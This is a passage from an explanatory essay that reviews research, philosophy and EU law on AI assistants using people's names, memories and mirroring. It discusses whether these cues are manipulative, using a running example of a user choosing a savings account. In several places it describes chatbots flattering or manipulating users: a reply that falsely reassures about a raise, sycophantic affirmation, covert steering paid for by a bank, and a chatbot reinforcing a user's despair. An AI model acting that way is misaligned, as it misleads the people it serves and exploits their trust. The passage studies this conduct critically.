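| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.24) | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) |
| Creepiness | −0.19 (−0.44 to 0.06) | −0.06 (−0.31 to 0.19) |
| Willingness to act on the first day's advice | −0.34 (−0.56 to −0.12) | −0.39 (−0.63 to −0.15) |

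The data don't establish the claim in one of the paper's figure captions that memory reduced creepiness, because the interval includes zero. But the results are also hard to reconcile with an average increase in creepiness of more than 0.06 points from memory, or 0.19 points from the survey profile. Even the larger of these increases would be small, since the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings differed) of roughly 1.7 points.

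A few people can react strongly without changing the average much. If one person in twenty found the survey-based chatbot two points creepier and nobody else's rating changed, the average would rise by only 0.1, well inside the interval. Others may have rated it lower, because the questionnaire also asked how strange and awkward the chatbot was, and a chatbot that has forgotten yesterday's conversation can seem strange too.

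The survey group's result is some evidence against the view that people object when a chatbot knows things they didn't expect it to know. These participants had filled in the survey as an eligibility check, so they had little reason to expect a chatbot to use it later. Yet they did not find the chatbot noticeably creepier. One explanation is that the researchers told the model to personalize subtly and not to say that it had the survey. For example, it might recommend the library as a good quiet spot without adding that the user likes quiet places. Participants could still tell, and they rated the replies as more personalized than the control group did, by about 0.9 points out of 7. But the trial tested discreet personalization, so its results may not extend to an assistant that explicitly mentions a user's divorce.

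People's reports about disclosure didn't quite match their behavior. All groups reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the days went by, and personalization made no difference to these reports. The researchers also had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that people revealed about themselves in the chat logs. The count rose by 0.16 per session without personalization and by a further 0.10 with memory. Averaged over the week, the memory group's count was 3.34 and the control group's 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

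So memory may lead people to reveal more without feeling that they have. They may be more comfortable, or they may just find it easier to add something new when they don't have to repeat what they have already said. The researchers had not committed to this exploratory analysis in advance, and it needs repeating.

Personalization did not make people noticeably more gullible either. In a final task, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy an AI's suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, though this result was also exploratory. These small effects are consistent with research on political persuasion, where personalization also adds little.

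### Whether the unease passes

Akbulut and colleagues asked about creepiness only once, after the fifth session, so their trial can't show whether people found the chatbot creepy at first and had stopped minding by the end. Their closest daily measure was a question about whether people would act on the advice the chatbot had just given them.

On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may have been reactance, because a chatbot that seems to know things about a person it has only just met can come across as presumptuous. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember that day. It differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions, which included that very few of its replies should be generic. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions may explain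 the difference. The survey group's chatbot had similar instructions and a full profile, yet that group's willingness was only 0.05 points lower than the memory group's, well within the margin of error. Most of the first-day effect therefore probably had little to do with personal knowledge.

Willingness to follow the advice then rose in every group. It rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, but not significantly faster in the memory group. The estimates still put the survey group about 0.2 points behind the control group on the last day, and the memory group about 0.3 points behind. At the end of the week, both personalized groups also agreed less than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, though all three had become more accepting overall. If people had warmed to personalization, one would expect the personalized groups to be more accepting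 than the control group.

A longer trial gives a better idea of how people respond once the novelty has worn off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some had an AI that could draw on their earlier chats. They noticed this and rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among people whose AI had no memory. But memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, or affect their wellbeing. It shifted their view of the AI slightly from tool towards friend, by 3 points out of 100, and made the AI seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points.

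People can like an assistant and still find it a little creepy. But strong unease that lasted for weeks would probably have made people like the AI less, and they did not like it less. This supports the view that the unease is small, and counts somewhat against the idea that memory is a great attraction.

Kirk and colleagues found that people get used to an assistant, though the finding is about its personality rather than personalization. They varied how much the AI did to build a relationship with the user, such as using humor, displaying emotion and claiming to have lived through things. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so.

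People did not lose interest in the AI as they found it less appealing. Their sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and it increased more with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Continued use is therefore a doubtful sign that someone has come to approve of an assistant, since she may not be enjoying it more.

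### Paid volunteers and set topics

These trials may also have recruited people who were unusually comfortable with personalization. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, and all of them had agreed to five daily sessions and completed the long personal survey beforehand. Anyone who hates sharing such details could have stayed away. Unease does not seem to have made many people quit once the sessions began. Of the 1,107 who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

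The set topics probably mattered more. Personal history is nearly always relevant in a conversation about relationships. When the subject is family boundaries, a chatbot that takes account of someone's difficult mother is using that fact where it belongs. Ruth's assistant, by contrast, brought her divorce into a question about savings. The trial's chatbot also used only what people had stated. It was instructed not to speculate further and had no access to emails or photos. In the advertising studies, people objected most to the use of facts that were inferred or came from elsewhere.

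Private use would not necessarily produce more unease. People who consult their own assistant choose the subject and need the answer, so they may put up with more than a volunteer who is there for the money. But a volunteer can expect the researchers to keep her data confidential and the chatbot to be gone in a week, while Ruth's assistant may go on collecting facts about her for years.

### Getting used to something is not endorsing it

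People can also stop reacting to a practice because they have given up trying to avoid it. In a second round of the shopping game, the odds of using the personalized AI were about six times as high for people whose data had leaked in the first round as for others. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people may have become habituated or resigned. But only people who had chosen the AI in the first round could have their data leaked, and the analysis did not adjust for that choice. The result may largely reflect some people liking the AI's terms in both rounds.

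Other results from the game suggest that the leaks did bother people. Before the second round, participants could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak. Those who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins on average, while those who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs. Participants who faced a leak also reported feeling more betrayed than those who faced the lottery. People can therefore keep using a service while resenting what it did and being willing to pay for protection.

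Akbulut and colleagues propose "reflective endorsement" as a guide for designers, who would ask whether people still approve of what they have shared when they look back on it, and let them remove it if they don't. Many users have never had occasion to look back. In the field study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of the ChatGPT users had not known that the memory feature existed, including 55% of those with entries stored in it, so they had not agreed to exchange personal information for personalization.

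Participants in the field study read the memories ChatGPT had saved. Afterwards, 23% of those asked said they planned to remove something for reasons such as privacy, 36% said they might, and 42% wanted no changes. Most still saw a use for the feature, and 91% said they would use it in future. This is good evidence for the view because the participants had just seen what ChatGPT had stored.

In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants put 13 questions to their own chatbots. After seeing the answers, only 26% chose to keep personalization on. Among Gemini users, the share fell from 92% to 27%. The researchers conclude that many people changed their minds once they saw personalization at work.

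However, the first question asked people to say yes or no to using the feature, while the second asked whether they wanted instructions for turning it off. Anyone who declined the instructions had to say either that they would turn it off themselves or that they preferred to keep it on. The researchers had also told everyone to enable personalization for the study, so some people may only have been restoring their usual settings. The wording probably exaggerates the fall but is unlikely to account for all of it. Checking a few weeks later who had left the feature on would give a better estimate.

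## The view that names, memories and mirroring are manipulative in themselves

A third group of critics argues that an assistant that uses a person's name, recalls her past and copies her manner is imitating a relationship that does not exist. They say the imitation wins trust the assistant has not earned, whether or not she feels uneasy. They care little whether users switch personalization off or get used to it. They worry more about users who feel comfortable, because a user who finds the assistant creepy is at least on her guard.

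The argument compares an assistant with a human adviser. Suppose Ruth asks a friend where to put $5,000 and he brings up her divorce. She has evidence that he listened to her and probably wishes her well, so she can reasonably check his advice less carefully than a stranger's. An assistant can make the same remark by retrieving a line of text, and could do so just as easily if the company behind it wanted to sell her something. But Ruth learned whom to trust by dealing with people, and she may respond the same way to signs of closeness from software.

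*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) describes how this could work. People tend to trust those who seem similar to them. They also enjoy an interaction more when an AI system mimics their emotions and behavior, which makes it easier to build trust and rapport. Trust then makes them more receptive to sound and manipulative arguments alike. The paper calls harm that lies in how an influence works "process harm". It finds some risk of this in any rapport with an AI, partly because AI systems cannot have emotions or form bonds with people.

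That claim is about risk and is weaker than the critics' view. The same rapport could help Ruth take in good advice or help someone mislead her, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone has manipulated her.

### Names, memories and mirroring in early chatbots

The legal scholar Joshua Krook makes one of the fullest arguments for this view in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025). He describes using a person's name to create "a false sense of personal connection" as a common trick that dates back to ELIZA, a chatbot from the mid-1960s. The history is a little different, and the difference affects which of the three cues (names, memories or mirroring) the early evidence supports.

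*ELIZA*, Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, explains how his program of the same name worked. The program searched each message for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. It could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without any information about what unhappiness is.

ELIZA also had a simple form of memory. When "my" was the most important keyword in a message, the program saved a reworded copy for later. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user types that her boyfriend made her come here. A dozen messages later she types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and printed a saved line, but the question looks like a therapist's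 insight.

ELIZA's published script did not use names, however. If a user typed the word "name", it replied, "I am not interested in names." If a user typed "I am Ruth", it might have asked how long she had been Ruth. Krook's evidence is a sentence that says "including the user's string [username]" in answers helped maintain an illusion of understanding, but he added the word in brackets. The same sentence appears in *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016). There, "string" most naturally means the text the user typed, which would make the sentence about mirroring.

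Later chatbots did use names. Pereira and colleagues reproduce transcripts from the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges talk to chatbots and assess how human they seem. The 1997 winner, Converse, told a judge it was nice to meet him, called him Elliott and moved straight on to the previous night's news. Rose, the 2014 winner, could still recall a judge's name several questions later, but also said in that conversation that a kitten is bigger than a cat. A chatbot can evidently remember a name while understanding very little, which is part of what worries the critics.

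Krook's mistake about names doesn't affect most of his argument, since mirroring and memory do go back to ELIZA. Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some users that ELIZA wasn't human. He thought they supplied most of the understanding themselves. If a patient mentions a boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum feared that people who credited a machine with understanding might then credit it with good judgment.

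*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) argues that today's chatbots continue this tradition. ELIZA's script cast the program as therapist and the user as client, and the program accepted whatever the user said. Chatbots built on large language models also affirm what users say and keep both sides in familiar roles. In the mirroring reply, Ruth's assistant plays a supportive friend who is sure she will get her raise.

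### Krook's three conditions

Krook argues that chatbots may be manipulative "by their very nature". Companies profit from keeping people engaged, so they have a reason to design chatbots that build rapport. He considers this rapport fake because the chatbot isn't human. We like someone who looks sad at a funeral because we take the sadness to be genuine. A chatbot that displays sympathy can win the same trust without deserving it. Krook adds that an AI could manipulate people on a larger scale than any human and tailor its words more closely to each individual.

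Drawing on earlier work, he lists three components of manipulation: the manipulator intends to change someone's decision, has an incentive to do so and can plausibly deny it. Personal cues make denial especially easy. If Ruth accuses a company of using her name to soften her up, the company can say the name was only a courtesy, and she cannot prove otherwise from the assistant's reply.

Intention is the hardest condition to apply to software, so Krook looks at what the designers intended. Sometimes they state it, as when the makers of the companion app Replika promised users "an actual emotional connection". He also counts indirect intention, using Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit the king. Similarly, designers who set out to create an artificial friend may indirectly intend to hold people's attention for long periods. Krook suggests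 it could also be enough that the designers should have foreseen the effect.

Each step makes intention easier to establish but weakens its meaning. By the last one, a company "intends" any outcome it should have foreseen, even if nobody there wanted it. That may be a sensible standard for legal responsibility, but it fits poorly with the condition of deniability, because a company that didn't want the outcome has no aim to hide.

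The incentive Krook describes gives a company that profits from engagement a reason to keep Ruth coming back and paying for her subscription, but not necessarily a reason to influence where she puts her savings. The personal cues could therefore do no harm to her choice of savings account and still be part of an effort to keep her using the assistant. This charge against ordinary personal cues is more plausible than the charge that they steer particular decisions.

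Krook's main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot that was also named Eliza. His widow blames the chatbot. Krook thinks it mirrored the man's reasoning and reinforced his despair, though he accepts that the death would be difficult to attribute to the chatbot alone. The conversations involved much more than a familiar manner, so the case can't show that personal cues manipulate people by themselves.

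### Hidden influence and its rivals

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Nissenbaum also developed the theory of contextual integrity, which concerns whether information has left its proper setting, whereas this account concerns what someone does with it. A companion paper by the same authors, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They think its deepest harm is to autonomy, so a company could wrong Ruth even if she ended up with the better account.

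The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, surveys the hidden-influence theory and its rivals. The main objection to the theory is that some manipulation is open. People generally notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty, but these tactics can still work. Noggle raises the same objection to the deniability condition, which Krook takes from the political theorist Gregory Whitfield. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, makes no secret of what he wants.

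Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or an excessive focus on something that hardly matters. This view explains why guilt trips are manipulative, since they produce more guilt than the facts justify, but it doesn't easily explain nagging. A third view covers nagging by treating some manipulation as pressure that makes refusal unpleasant without amounting to coercion. Many philosophers accept both as forms of manipulation, although it is hard to say what they have in common.

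Michael Klenk thinks a manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether the method reveals any reason for that person to do what the manipulator wants. His account is useful for thinking about companies, because a company can be careless in this way without planning to deceive anyone. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear cases, which have features such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency.

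None of these definitions makes every personal cue manipulative. For that, the critics need a broader definition that counts any influence other than a reason as manipulation. Ruth's name is no reason to choose an account, so under this definition, using it manipulates her if it sways her at all. But as Noggle points out, the definition also covers dressing up for a job interview, since one good suit is little evidence of what a person is like at work. Few people would call that manipulation, at least if they meant the word as a criticism.

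### The savings account under each test

In Ruth's example, whether a reply counts as manipulative depends heavily on the definition. The table applies each test to the assistant's four replies about her savings, and to the version that alluded to her hard year only to offer sympathy.

| Test | Plain | Name | Divorce as a reason | Divorce as sympathy | Slang and the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
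| Intention, incentive and deniability, if the company gains nothing from her choice | No | No | No | No | No |
| The same conditions, if a bank secretly pays the company to steer her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | If it sways her unnoticed | No | If it sways her unnoticed | If it sways her unnoticed |
| Trickery | No | Only if she takes it as a sign of real closeness | No, if her costs are unpredictable | Yes | Yes, about the raise |
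| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | No | If the company uses it to persuade | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows depend entirely on the company. If a bank secretly pays it to steer customers toward the easy-access account, even the plain reply meets Krook's three conditions, although it contains only true and relevant facts. That may be a fair judgment on the company, but it has nothing to do with personal cues. The conditions also leave out how the influence works, so Krook adopts a definition from Susser and colleagues, which he summarizes as changing decisions through deception or trickery. Under that definition, the wording of the reply matters again.

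Most of the tests give different results for the two replies about the divorce, because only the first gives Ruth a reason she can check. But that reply could still be manipulative if the assistant mentioned the divorce and left out a stored fact that favored the fixed account, such as a large emergency fund. Noggle notes that choosing which true information to present can be manipulative.

In the mirroring reply, the slang raises the same issue as the name. The unfounded promise about the raise is worse because it could influence Ruth's choice only by pleasing her. A coming raise gives her no particular reason to prefer easy access to the money, and if anything it would make locking the money away safer. Philosophers who favor the trickery account disagree about whether the manipulator must know that the belief is faulty. If that knowledge is required, critics have to find someone at the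 company who had it; otherwise, the faulty belief may be enough.

None of the replies pressures Ruth. The assistant would be pressuring her if it said that, after everything they had been through together, her picking the other account would hurt it.

### What defenders of personal cues can answer

People often use each other's names and pick up each other's way of talking, usually without manipulating anyone. Cohen would count much of this behavior as manipulation, but he denies that manipulation is typically bad, since it spares people awkwardness and helps them cooperate. Critics who accepted his view could still call these cues manipulative, but they could not assume that the cues are therefore bad.

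Critics can answer that an assistant's good manners, unlike ordinary ones, have no person behind them. Whether that matters depends on what Ruth takes the cue to mean. Hardly anyone who gets a form letter from the bank concludes from seeing their name that the manager knows them. If Ruth reads her name in a chatbot's reply the same way, it gives her no false belief. Krook replies that knowing a chatbot is artificial doesn't stop people from becoming attached to it, and ELIZA's users are some evidence for that.

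The trials by Akbulut, Kirk and their colleagues only partly support him, since memory did little to make a chatbot seem closer or more like a friend. People do become attached to chatbots, but much of that attachment seems to come from the conversation itself, with or without personal cues.

A second reply, that a visible cue can't be a hidden influence, is too quick, because Ruth can see a cue without seeing what it does to her. Her name is the first word of the answer, and she may even have told the assistant to use it. But the definition given by Susser and colleagues requires that the influence be hidden, and that she couldn't easily become aware of it. Ruth can take a few seconds to reread the answer without her name and ask whether it is still convincing. It is harder for her to undo the effect of a month of conversations in which the assistant has always taken her side. Experiments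 can establish whether personal cues influence decisions at all.

The model's lack of intentions is a more serious problem for the critics. If a model has no aims, a reply can be manipulative only because of what the developer wanted or neglected. Krook expects courts to reason in much the same way, by treating the chatbot as a tool and examining the people who made or used it. On this view, two companies could produce the same friendly sentence, one to help users and the other to keep them from leaving, and only the second would be manipulating them. The cue would not be manipulative in itself, and Ruth could not tell from reading it whether she was being manipulated.

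Klenk's idea of carelessness still supports some of the critics' case. A company might train a model on users' ratings, find that it has become chatty and agreeable, and leave it that way because people keep coming back. Nobody there decided to manipulate Ruth, but the company meets Klenk's definition if it relies on that manner to influence people and never asks whether the replies give them good reasons. The charge is then about how the company developed and tested the assistant.

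The cue may also serve Ruth's own purposes. She might have asked the assistant to talk casually, or to remind her of her divorce whenever she is about to tie up money. Such a reminder helps her act on a decision she has already made. But benefiting her is not a complete defense. Noggle gives the example of someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing overall, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Whether Ruth asked for the cue, and what her request covered, matters more than the benefit. A request for a casual tone, for example, does not cover false reassurance about a raise.

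### The ban in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its ban on some manipulative AI systems has applied since February 2, 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), companies may not sell or use a system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques." The ban covers only techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

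Krook thinks significant harm will be difficult to prove with chatbots. On intention, he relies on an explanatory passage in the European Parliament's draft of July 2023, under which a provider need not have intended the harm. He concludes that the Act treats intention as a matter of what was reasonably foreseeable. This goes further than the passage, which covers only whether the provider intended harm. A company can use a manipulative technique on purpose without wanting to hurt anyone. The final article supports his case in another way, because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behavior as well as those that have that aim.

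The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. The guidelines treat physical, financial and psychological harm as relevant. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

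An ordinary personal cue would almost certainly not fall under the ban. Ruth's name is not subliminal, and she learns from the reply what easy access costs, so it would be hard to argue that the name appreciably impaired her ability to decide. Even the sympathetic version, which comes closer to a manipulative technique, costs her at most $25 a year in interest, far below significant harm. The Act therefore does not cover most of what the critics object to. Krook adds that most chatbots face little more than a duty to disclose that they are AI, which he considers inadequate because people can form attachments to a chatbot they know is artificial.

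Personal cues could still matter in a case about a longer pattern of behavior, since harm under the Act can build up over time. Suppose an assistant used what a lonely user had confided over months to persuade her to move her life savings into a risky product, and the company earned a commission. The remembered confidences would be part of the evidence, but regulators would have to show that using them this way impaired her judgment and that she would otherwise have left her money where it was.

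## When an assistant uses a person's name

A name is usually the least informative personal detail an assistant can use, but people have repeatedly complained about how ChatGPT uses names. At first they said it used their names too much, and more recently some have said it doesn't use them enough.

### The complaints of April 2025

In mid-April 2025, people noticed that ChatGPT was calling them by their first names, although they had not asked it to. The name appeared sometimes in the reply and sometimes in the displayed reasoning, the notes that some models show while they work on an answer. Willison posted on April 17 that he found the names in the reasoning creepy and unnecessary, Nerdschalk reported. Another developer, Nick Dobos, called it "insanely creepy" and said he had been trying to turn it off, according to NDTV. A third user compared it to having a teacher who kept calling their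 name, according to dev.ua's summary of the original TechCrunch report.

These users may have disliked different things. The first two described perceived creepiness. The teacher comparison is more about attention, since a pupil expects a teacher to know their name but may feel singled out if they keep hearing it.

Names in the model's reasoning are odder still, because the reasoning isn't addressed to the user. NDTV quoted someone who had read "Daniel is working through XYZ" when the model was doing the work. Daniel might have felt he was reading somebody's notes about him, where his name couldn't serve as a friendly greeting.

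TechCrunch found dozens of posts on X from confused or worried users. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, so the posts can't show how common the reaction was. OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for comment when the report came out.

### Where the names came from

Some users could point to a likely source of the name. In *Stop using my personal name*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the writer believed the name came from a billing account and asked whether ChatGPT would use their credit card and phone number next. The writer had memory switched on, but a search of past chats found no mention of the full name before that day. If the writer was right about the source, using the name breached contextual integrity, because people give a billing name to pay and don't expect it to appear in conversation.

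Other users said they had never given ChatGPT their names. Their screenshots could show that a name had appeared, but not whether their accounts contained it. The profile that Willison later got ChatGPT to print included his account name, so the model can receive a name that a user entered at signup but never mentioned in a chat. A user who had forgotten entering it could honestly say she had never told ChatGPT her name. None of these reports establishes that ChatGPT guessed a name or got it from outside the account.

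It is also unclear why the names started appearing when they did. One possible cause is the memory upgrade of April 10, 2025, which Willison (2025) described as a major change in *Building software on top of Large Language Models*. The timing fits, but some people reported seeing their names with memory and personalization turned off. If they were right about their settings, memory can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT may have taken the names from account details, or OpenAI may have changed how often the model used a name it already had.

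### The opposite complaint in 2026

OpenAI has since confirmed that it adjusts how often its models use names. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that in September 2026 users complained that ChatGPT started nearly every response with their name. OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, one user complained that ChatGPT had not used their name in six conversations, although it had the name. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid names unless they asked for them.

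An assistant's explanation of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence, but OpenAI largely backed this one up. OpenAI's Justin Bleuel wrote that the company had asked the previous model to use names less and had "overcorrected". The company began rolling out a fix in December.

The view that people object to unexpected knowledge explains the complaints of April 2025 better than those of September 2026. By then, people were objecting to how often ChatGPT used their names, which can irritate even someone who knows where the name came from. The complaints in November support the view that some people welcome personalization. In one, a user in the Reddit community MyBoyfriendIsAI reported that ChatGPT remembered their preferred nickname but used generic pet names instead. Someone who treats a chatbot as a partner has an obvious reason to want the right name, but that reason may not apply to someone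 asking about spreadsheets.

Bleuel's statement is also useful to critics who judge manipulation by the designers' intent. How often the assistant uses a person's name is partly the company's decision, so these critics can ask why it chose that frequency and what it measured before and after the change.

### Names in marketing email

The largest experiments on names come from marketing email, and their results conflict. Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work* describes a 2018 paper by Navdeep Sahni, Christian Wheeler and Pradeep Chintagunta, who worked with a test-preparation company, the online marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University. Each organization sent some emails with the recipient's name in the subject line and others without it.

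In the main experiment, adding the name raised the share of people who opened the email from 9.05% to 10.80%. The share who became sales leads rose from 0.39% to 0.51%, or roughly one more lead for every 800 emails. The share who unsubscribed, an option for anyone who resented the email, fell from 1.2% to 1.0%. The effects were similar whether companies were trying to win new customers or keep existing ones.

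Wattal, Telang and colleagues (2012) reached the opposite conclusion in *What's in a “Name”?*, which analyzed more than 10 million emails that a website sent to over 600,000 customers. Customers responded negatively when an email greeted them by name, especially if they didn't know the firm well, and positively when the firm used their product preferences without saying so. The researchers suggest that people may not have realized that the preference-based emails used their personal information. Like the banner ads Goldfarb and Tucker studied, the emails seem to have worked better when the personalization was discreet.

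Temple University's *Personalized junk email repels potential customers* (2012) reports that 95% of people responded negatively to their names. Wattal and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed customers to differ in their responses, so the figure most likely counts everyone whose estimated response was negative, however slightly. It does not measure how many people complained.

Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Sahni and colleagues put the name in the subject line, where it could help an email stand out in an inbox. A greeting can't do that, because people see it only after opening the email. Sahni and colleagues also ran experiments comparing emails with and without the name, whereas Wattal and colleagues used a model to separate the name's effect from other differences between customers. I would therefore give the experiments more weight on the effect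 of a name in a subject line, but they don't show that a greeting has the same effect.

Fear of fraud may also have mattered. Wattal told reporters that many people were wary of emails because of phishing, identity theft and credit card fraud. A stranger who knows the recipient's name could be a scammer, which would explain why the greeting did most harm among people who didn't know the firm. But fear of fraud can't fully explain the results, because names also helped companies attract new customers in the later experiments.

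### Chatbots that remember a name

*Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known chatbot study to include names. People chatted twice, about ten days apart, with a scripted bot that assessed their risk from Covid-19. The bot introduced itself as a human doctor, an AI doctor or a human doctor with AI assistance. In the second chat, it welcomed some people by name and recalled whether they had heart disease and how often they washed their hands. It asked the others for all three details again.

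The analysis covered 212 people. When the AI doctor remembered them, they tended to find the chat more intrusive and were less inclined to follow the advice. The pattern was reversed for the other two doctors. But neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05 (both had p = 0.09). The paper also reports identical test statistics for the two measures, which may be a reporting error.

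A bigger problem was that 54 of the 69 people who were supposed to be talking to a human doctor thought they had talked to an AI. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, grouping people by what they believed. The result for following advice became significant (p = 0.036), while the one for intrusiveness largely disappeared (p = 0.29). This analysis loses the main advantage of random assignment, since people who took a scripted bot for a human may have differed from the rest in other ways.

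Across all the doctors, people who felt that the doctor recognized them as individuals were no more likely to find the chat intrusive (correlation 0.01) and were somewhat more willing to follow the advice (0.32). These correlations can't rule out a problem specific to AI doctors, but they give little support to the idea that being recognized generally feels intrusive.

The study can't isolate the effect of using a person's name, because the name always appeared with the two health details. The comparison group's bot also asked people what they would like to be called, so the experiment compared remembering a name with asking for it again. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) describes the study's findings on intrusiveness as conflicting. It also cites a 2017 study in which people found a chatbot more affectionate when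 it remembered their names or earlier remarks, but that study doesn't separate the effect of names from that of remarks either.

Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up, *When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024), which compared medical details with social ones. Patients were more satisfied with an AI doctor that recalled social details, but only if they had control over their privacy. According to Penn State's *Personal info and privacy control may be key to better visits*, the 382 participants had talked about things like their jobs and favorite activities. A doctor can use the fact that a patient likes hiking when giving advice about exercise, but a name doesn't help with advice, so the result may not apply to names.

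Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems*, tested four versions of a Hindi voice bot that answered questions about farming. Users most liked the two that called them by their preferred names, but these also had cartoon faces and more elaborate greetings, and only five people took part. Users gave a bot a low trust rating when it misunderstood a question, whether or not it had used their names.

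None of these studies varies only whether the assistant uses the person's name, and none tests an assistant like today's ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The scripted bots used the name mainly in greetings, so the studies also provide little evidence about an assistant that repeats it in every reply.

### What a name adds when it tells the user nothing

Sahni and colleagues considered several ways a name could make an email more effective. It might catch the recipient's attention, please her because people tend to like themselves, or signal that the message is relevant to her. Their results suggest that people put more effort into reading the rest of an email that has their name on it.

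An assistant has less to gain from catching attention. Ruth is waiting for the answer to her question, so she will probably read it with or without her name. If the name did make her read more carefully, it would help her notice a weak argument as well as a strong one, which would be close to the opposite of manipulation.

The critics' concern is closer to the pleasant feeling that hearing one's name can produce. B2B News (2025) cites the Valens Clinic, a psychiatric practice in Dubai, which says that using someone's name signals acceptance and helps a relationship develop. Overuse can seem artificial or even manipulative, especially if the speaker has no feelings. This is an expert's explanation, not a test of ChatGPT, but it fits the complaints about frequency. It also implies that clumsy use of names may protect people by making them suspicious, while occasional use could create warmth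 without being noticed.

The suggestion of relevance could mislead Ruth more directly. If the reply begins "Ruth, the easy-access account", she may think the assistant has considered her circumstances, when it has only added her name to an answer it would have given anyone. She might then check the advice less carefully.

A name is sometimes useful information. When a family shares a tablet, Ruth can see from her name in the greeting that she is in her own account and that the assistant is drawing on its memories of her, not of her son. She only needs that confirmation once, which may be why people who accept their name in a greeting get tired of it at the start of every answer.

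Researchers could test these explanations by giving people the same answers from a current assistant, using their name never, once or in every reply. Some participants would type their names into the chat, and for others the assistant would take the name from their account. If the main problem is that the assistant unexpectedly knows the name, a single use should bother the second group more. If the problem is repetition, both groups should mind the name more when it appears in every reply. The researchers should also ask whether people thought the advice took their circumstances into account, since a name could give that impression without making anyone uneasy.

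## When an assistant refers back to earlier conversations

Referring to an earlier conversation can improve the answer to Ruth's question and save her from explaining her divorce again, which using her name can't do. But it also shows her that a company has kept what she said. The same reference can therefore please one person and disturb another, and researchers have tried to find out why.

### A chatbot that quoted people back to themselves

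Cox and colleagues ran an early controlled test in 2023. They used university notice boards to recruit 169 people who did not floss every day. Each person talked to a scripted chatbot about flossing for a few minutes once a week for three weeks. From the second week, one group's chatbot quoted what they had typed before, as in "Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'". Another group's chatbot paraphrased their words, saying they had mentioned last week that their teeth hurt. The control chatbot referred to the earlier discussion only in general terms. All three chatbots responded to what people typed in the current session.

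The table compares each kind of reference with the control chatbot at the end of the third week.

| Statement people rated from 1 to 7 | Quoting | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot seemed engaged | Higher (p = 0.044) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| It was not paying attention | Lower (p = 0.016) | Lower (p = 0.013) |
| It was intelligent | Higher (p = 0.030) | Higher (p = 0.009) |
| It was competent | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.033) |
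| I would want to continue using it | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| It was collecting too much personal information | Higher (p = 0.023) | No significant difference |
| My privacy has been invaded | Higher, but not significant (p = 0.068) | Higher, but not significant (p = 0.087) |
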